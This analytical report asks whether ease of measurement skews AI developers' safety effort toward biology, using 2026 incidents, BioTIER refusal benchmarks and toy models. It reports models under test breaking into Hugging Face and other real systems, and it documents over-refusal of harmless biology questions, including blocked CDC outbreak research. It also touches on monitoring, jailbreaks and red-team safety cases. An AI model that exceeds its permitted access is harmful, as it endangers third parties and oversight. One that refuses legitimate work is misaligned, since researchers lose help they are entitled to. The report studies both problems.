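In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI isolated risky work from its networks, slowed testing and held back its largest planned training run of one type. OpenAI also built monitoring intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

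Cyber capabilities were easy to test long before July. If ease of measurement had determined how much effort developers made, much of this work should have started earlier. Instead, developers did more after models had attacked real companies, which suggests they were responding to visible danger.

However, OpenAI's tests of Astra raised the possibility of a Critical rating only weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the tests and the breach each contributed to its changes. OpenAI maintained that the changes were not solely a response to the breach. Much of the new work also protects against models that act on their own, so it isn't good evidence about how developers rank different kinds of misuse.

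OpenAI has also done more about cyber misuse. In November, it restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers and rated the model Critical, one level above its predecessor. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings about the operating system, with proposed fixes.

The restriction had limited effect. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* notes that two weeks later OpenAI put GPT-6.2, which has comparable cyber abilities, on general sale. The public version had stricter refusals, so its users may not have been able to use those abilities fully. Still, the release suggests that commercial interest limits how far a developer will go to guard against a risk, even one it measures well and rates as Critical.

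This evidence provides little support for the filtering explanation, because developers struggle to separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones in both biology and cyber, and OpenAI uses vetted access in both.

### Weighing the cases

The table gives a verdict on each case. "Supports" means that measurability predicts the decision better than its rivals do.

| Case | Best explanation | Verdict on measurability |
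|---|---|---|
| OpenAI demotes nuclear risk | Measurability, together with physical barriers to building a weapon | Partly supports |
| Cohere leaves out risks with immature methods | Measurability | Supports |
| OpenAI drops "unknown unknowns" | Measurability | Supports, but doesn't favour biology |
| OpenAI removes persuasion | Irreversibility and the definition of severe harm | Against |
| OpenAI tracks self-improvement | Irreversibility | Against |
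| OpenAI puts biology before chemistry | Severity | Undecided |
| Anthropic activates safeguards in 2025 | Severity | Mostly against |
| Google DeepMind tracks manipulation | Severity or government demand | Mostly against |
| Cyber effort rises in 2026 | Visible danger and new test results | Undecided |

Adding up the verdicts would be a mistake, because some cases are much more informative than others. Bayes' rule gives a better way to combine them. For two competing explanations, it says

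new odds = old odds × (probability of the decision under one explanation / its probability under the other)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether measurability or irreversibility explains OpenAI's priorities. She puts the probability that OpenAI would remove persuasion at 60% if measurability guided it and 80% if irreversibility did, so the odds on measurability fall to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 to 1. For the demotion of nuclear risk, she puts the probabilities at 70% and 20%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5, to about 2.6 to 1. For the tracking of self-improvement, she puts them at 20% and 70%, which cancels the previous change and returns the odds to 0.75 to 1, close to where she started.

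Her probabilities are invented, and a reader who chose different ones could reach a firmer conclusion. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is right, but OpenAI applies both conditions at once. It treats the three decisions as independent even though OpenAI made them all in the same document.

There are other reasons for caution. The sample may be unrepresentative, because OpenAI publishes more of its reasons than most developers do and so accounts for more than half of the cases. OpenAI's published reasons may also differ from its real ones. Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts praised the clearer categories in the 2025 changes, while others had concerns. Most of the cases concern which risks a developer lists, not how much it spends on them.

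The cases offer only limited support for the premise that ease of measurement raises effort on biology beyond what its expected harm warrants. Some developers exclude risks they can't study well, which may leave more attention for the remaining risks, but the cases don't show that biology would have ranked lower if it had been harder to test. The severity and irreversibility of biological harm explain its ranking at least as well as measurability does, and developers prioritised biology before they had good evidence of uplift.

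Measurability could become more important if developers adopt common limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. They suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it can't show whether a model is better at biology, persuasion or hacking. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to prioritise how well people can monitor a model, which is much harder to quantify.

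## What the bias would cost and how it could be corrected

If developers give biology more effort than its danger warrants, the loss depends on what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. Nobody has measured that loss, but an invented example gives a rough idea of its size.

### How much a lopsided split loses

A developer has 100 units of effort to divide between biology and one other risk. Each unit yields less than the last, because the team does the most useful work first. In each area, the result is

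harm avoided = a√x

where x is the effort spent there and a reflects how much good that effort can do. If a is the same in both areas, the best split is 50/50.

Now suppose the developer sees 60% of the harm it avoids in biology but only 30% in the other area, and divides its effort to make the visible total as large as possible. It will shift effort until one more unit would add the same visible result on either side, which happens when

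0.6/√x = 0.3/√(100 − x)

where x is the effort on biology. So √x is twice √(100 − x), biology gets four times as much effort, and the split is 80/20. If biology showed four times the share of its results, it would get 16 times the effort.

| Visible share in biology, compared with the other area | Split of effort | Harm avoided in biology | Harm avoided in the other area | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
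| Equal | 50/50 | 7.1a | 7.1a | 14.1a | None |
| Twice as large | 80/20 | 8.9a | 4.5a | 13.4a | 5% |
| Four times as large | 94/6 | 9.7a | 2.4a | 12.1a | 14% |

The total loss is modest because the first few units provide much of the protection, and even the neglected area gets those. But people exposed to the neglected risk lose 37% of their protection in the second case and 66% in the third.

The result also assumes that a is the same in both areas. The 80/20 split is best if effort in biology does twice as much good as effort in the other area, but it loses 20% if the reverse is true. An outsider therefore can't tell from a developer's budget split alone whether any of the budget is being wasted.

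The formula leaves out catastrophic tails, the small chances of enormous harm. Because it uses averages, it counts one disaster that kills a million people the same as a million separate deaths, although the disaster might also bring down governments or leave nobody to repair the damage. Returns also may not diminish smoothly if an attacker needs only one remaining gap.

It also leaves out harms that the developer has never listed. Suppose there is a third area, just as serious as the two on the list. A 50/50 split between those two would look optimal to the developer, but it would avoid 18% less harm than an even split among all three.

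### Thinner protection elsewhere

Anthropic's policy may be an example of the first harm, weaker protection in areas without a good measure. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of the policy warned that advanced cyber abilities could pose serious risks but said that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category without settling either.

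There is little sign that the omission has left anyone less protected. Anthropic has withheld Mythos Preview and, according to its help pages, has set its newer Opus models to pass some higher-risk hacking requests to an older one.

Some documented misuse falls outside the usual risk areas. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research which found that militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. Biosecurity practitioners interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argued that people who want to cause harm nearly always do better with a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, which are cheaper and easier to control than a disease. AI can also help plan those attacks.

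A developer could leave conventional explosives off its list of catastrophic risks because a bomb doesn't spread from person to person, not because the risk is hard to measure. Developers also forbid terrorist use in their general rules. To show that measurability is to blame, we would need a case where a developer judged two risks equally severe but protected less against the one it couldn't test.

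According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. This makes neglected dangers hard to find, because a company that never wrote a danger down has no record of neglecting it.

### Gaps within biology

A developer can also neglect parts of biology. Most tests concern known pathogens and people with little training, but Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes five cases of misuse, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, that involved working scientists. Anthropic suspected that they had links to a government or military in a country it doesn't serve, or had hidden who and where they were, or both. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* adds that three cases concerned viruses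 and two concerned toxins. A test of practical virology measures little about a model's ability to help with toxins, and a threshold for novices doesn't cover professional scientists.

Anthropic found no concrete evidence that any of the five meant harm, and their work may have been ordinary vaccine research. It closed the accounts out of caution. These cases also weaken the charge of neglect, because Anthropic identified them by investigating accounts, which did not require a test for that kind of user. In one case, the researcher had received only clerical help from Anthropic's weakest class of models.

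*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a gap. The BioTIER benchmark, from SecureBio, tests which biology questions a model will answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the few most dangerous topics | 249 | No general user |
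| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: research that people could misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, including some close to the dangerous ones | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues put every prompt to 52 models, ten times each. Even among the four models that refused dangerous questions most reliably, one theme in the most dangerous tier accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety. Ten companies made these models, so a gap that nearly all of them share suggests that they rely on similar ideas of what is dangerous. Developers may instead have disagreed with SecureBio about the risk, so the gap doesn't prove a streetlight effect. But a more detailed test exposed it, so in this case better measurement was the remedy.

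### False assurance and false alarm

A proxy can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate risk. A developer that looked only at novices' large gains on computer-based biology problems might have raised a false alarm, while one that looked only at the null laboratory result might have been falsely reassured.

Refusal scores can give false assurance because they go out of date. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again in July 2026, weeks after the first run. GPT-5.5 refused 52% of the dangerous prompts, down from 67%, and Grok 4.20 refused 68%, down from 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not change. A system card describes the safeguards at or just before a model's release, so a reader who relied on it a few months later could be badly wrong about them. SecureBio announced in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that it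 would repeat the test regularly.

Even a current score is only a proxy for safety. BioTIER asks each question once, without trying to trick the model, and records whether the model gives a substantive answer but not whether the answer is right. SecureBio plans to add tests of how well refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. A person who gets a refusal can also ask another model, and only 10 of the 398 prompts in the two dangerous tiers led every model to refuse at least seven times out of ten.

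Developers can guard against false assurance by treating a doubtful result as a bad one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this in biology, but it places some of the burden on people with legitimate questions.

### When biologists get refused

BioTIER also tests for over-refusal, using 144 prompts that a model should always answer. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models, which were also the best at refusing dangerous prompts. The table adds newer results from SecureBio.

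| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |
| Grok 4.7 (early October 2026) | 88.5% | 97% to 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (29 October 2026) | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5 November 2026) | About 99% | 56.7% |

In late October, Opus 5.5 refused more than 60% of the questions that SecureBio's specialists considered harmless. The refusal rate would be far lower for a school pupil, because 10 of the 24 themes in the harmless tier were deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous ones. Infectious-disease researchers work on those 10 themes.

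When a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, an older model answers instead. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Fable fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for "most requests related to biology and chemistry". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a narrower policy, under which users should see far fewer fallbacks for everyday health and education requests, and the newer Opus 5 takes over for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

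A fallback is milder than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But according to Anthropic's help pages, the classifiers also scan files and search results, so a scientist can trigger a fallback with words she never typed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company also offers vetted customers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed to support life sciences work. This helps large institutions more than a small laboratory that has never heard of the programme.

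Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who set out to design a vaccine against Lassa fever asks what happens when safeguards also restrict research meant to prevent disease. These accounts don't show how often safeguards obstruct such work or whether anyone fell ill because of a delay, but even a short delay can matter in an outbreak.

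Measurability bias does not cause all of this. Suppose people send a model a million biology questions, and 100 of them come from someone planning harm. A classifier that stops 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones will block 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Almost all the blocked questions are harmless because attackers are so rare. A developer that ranked risks purely by expected harm and still put biology at the top would have the same problem.

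So we should count only the extra strictness caused by ease of measurement as a cost of the bias. Anthropic gives caution as the reason for its strictness. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Alexandra Sanderford, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, says the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". Developers need that caution largely because they can't tell how much a model would help an attacker. The CDC episode is therefore better evidence that biological uplift is hard to measure than that it is easy to measure.

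Measurability could still add to the problem, because a company can easily count the dangerous prompts its model refuses but not the experiments that its refusals delayed. If it reports only the refusals of dangerous prompts, it has a visible reason to make the model refuse more but not less. BioTIER partly corrects this by scoring models on both dangerous and harmless prompts, and its results suggest that much of the over-refusal is avoidable. Opus 5.5 answered 19 percentage points more of the harmless prompts within a week, while its refusal of dangerous ones barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on dangerous prompts rose 28 points between May and July, with almost no change on harmless ones.

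### Why the focus may be worth it

Biology may deserve more effort than other risks whether or not it is easy to measure. Amodei considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Suppose a deliberate epidemic has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10 million people, which amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would save 2,500 lives a year on average, but the money spent on it would seem wasted in the 1,999 years out of 2,000 when there would have been no epidemic anyway.

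This argument depends on a reasonable estimate of the chance, which specialists disagree about. Olvera's practitioners doubt that AI will soon change the odds much, and she notes that the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that there was no scientific consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. If the chance in the example were one in 200,000, the safeguard would save 25 lives a year, and a developer could probably do more good elsewhere.

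The effort also helps with other risks. Besides biology, Anthropic now uses classifiers for hacking, requests about building advanced language models, and distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Work on other risks has offered lessons for biology too. Amodei said in June that the industry had benefited from facing the problem in cyber first and that the sciences would need similar trusted-access programmes. He suggested building on drug companies' existing protocols for dangerous materials.

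*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can be used for more than one kind of risk. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer then estimates the risk by combining these times with experts' judgments of how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. For example, suppose an attempt takes three months with an unprotected model and nine months with a protected one. If 50 people would persist for three months but only five would persist for nine months, the safeguards deter nine attempts out of ten. The developer repeats the exercise after release and tightens the safeguards before the estimated risk passes a limit set in advance.

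Someone still has to write the harmful requests and work out how harm could occur separately for each risk. Classifiers may also transfer poorly to persuasion, where a manipulator and an honest campaigner can ask for the same speech.

A strong safeguard doesn't protect much if attackers can use a different model. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) refused only 47% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that such models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. On this view, a developer might achieve more by putting additional effort into persuading others to adopt basic safeguards than into perfecting its own.

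### Uplift trials for every risk

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to become standard for all serious misuse risks. They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition, which many trials lack, shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on what the model wrote. If the model does better alone than with people, the trial may understate what a more skilful user could get from it.

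Because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want each trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold increase. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, a rough calculation using the normal approximation gives about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 to detect a doubling. Active Site had enough people to detect a fivefold increase but far too few to detect a doubling. Whether its result is reassuring depends on which increase developers should worry about, and they have not agreed on that.

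Trials would be most useful in cyber, where OpenAI's thresholds leave out help to human attackers. They would be less useful for persuasion, where the dispute is mainly about what counts as harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest trusting a harmless substitute for a dangerous task only after it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That is a low standard, and predicting a real attack from those tasks would still be guesswork.

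### Linking test results to harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put different risks on one scale by calculating expected harm with the model and subtracting expected harm without it. For each route an attacker might take, this gives

additional harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance of success and h the harm per success. Test scores help to estimate P₁. The estimate then depends on how the developer releases the model, with public access as the standard, a lower figure for vetted access and possibly a higher one if anyone can download it.

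Suppose criminals attempt some kind of fraud 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total damage rises from $200 million to $450 million a year. The harm more than doubles although attempts and the success rate each increase by only half, and a capability score alone would not show this.

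Even in cyber, which has records of past attacks, the inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in annual damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other values themselves, for illustration. For biology, they identify the missing evidence instead, which could at least help funders decide what to study next. But if managers took the numbers too seriously, they might move effort to cyber simply because it had a number, repeating the original mistake in a new area.

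### Asking experts and counting incidents

Where data are missing, developers can collect estimates from specialists in a structured way. Usually, the specialists estimate a quantity separately, explain their reasoning to one another and estimate again, and then someone combines their answers. This makes developers less dependent on whichever adviser speaks most confidently, and it works even for risks that have no test.

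Two experts in Olvera's article gave very different estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, while Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. The midpoints of these ranges have an ordinary average of about 4,000 and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of about 660, so the choice of averaging method changes the result sixfold. The experts' reasoning was more useful than either number, because it showed that they disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working at night, and researchers could investigate both questions.

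Incident data could correct both expert judgment and tests. If developers reported attempted misuse in a common format, outsiders could see which risks attract real attackers. But there will probably be few incidents in biology, and a lack of disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. Forty years without a catastrophe is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of up to about 7%, and most of those years came before capable AI models. Reports also depend on what developers look for, so a company with a large biology team and no persuasion team would report many biological incidents and hardly any manipulation.

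### Written reasons for leaving a risk out

The easiest correction is for developers to explain in writing why they exclude a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage, when an organisation sets its scope and criteria, determines which kinds of impact it emphasises later. A useful explanation would cover which criterion the risk fails, how severe the developer thinks it is, and what evidence would change the decision. If the only reason is that nobody can measure the risk, the developer should also say what it is spending on a better measure and when it will reconsider the risk.

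OpenAI has explained why it dropped persuasion, but not what evidence would lead it to restore the category. With a fuller explanation, outsiders could compare a company's reasons across risks and notice, for example, if it demanded a validated test for manipulation but accepted a rough proxy for biology. A company could still write a plausible explanation without changing what it does, and it can't explain why it left out a danger it has never thought of. Regulators or independent reviewers would have to read the explanations and be able to demand better ones.
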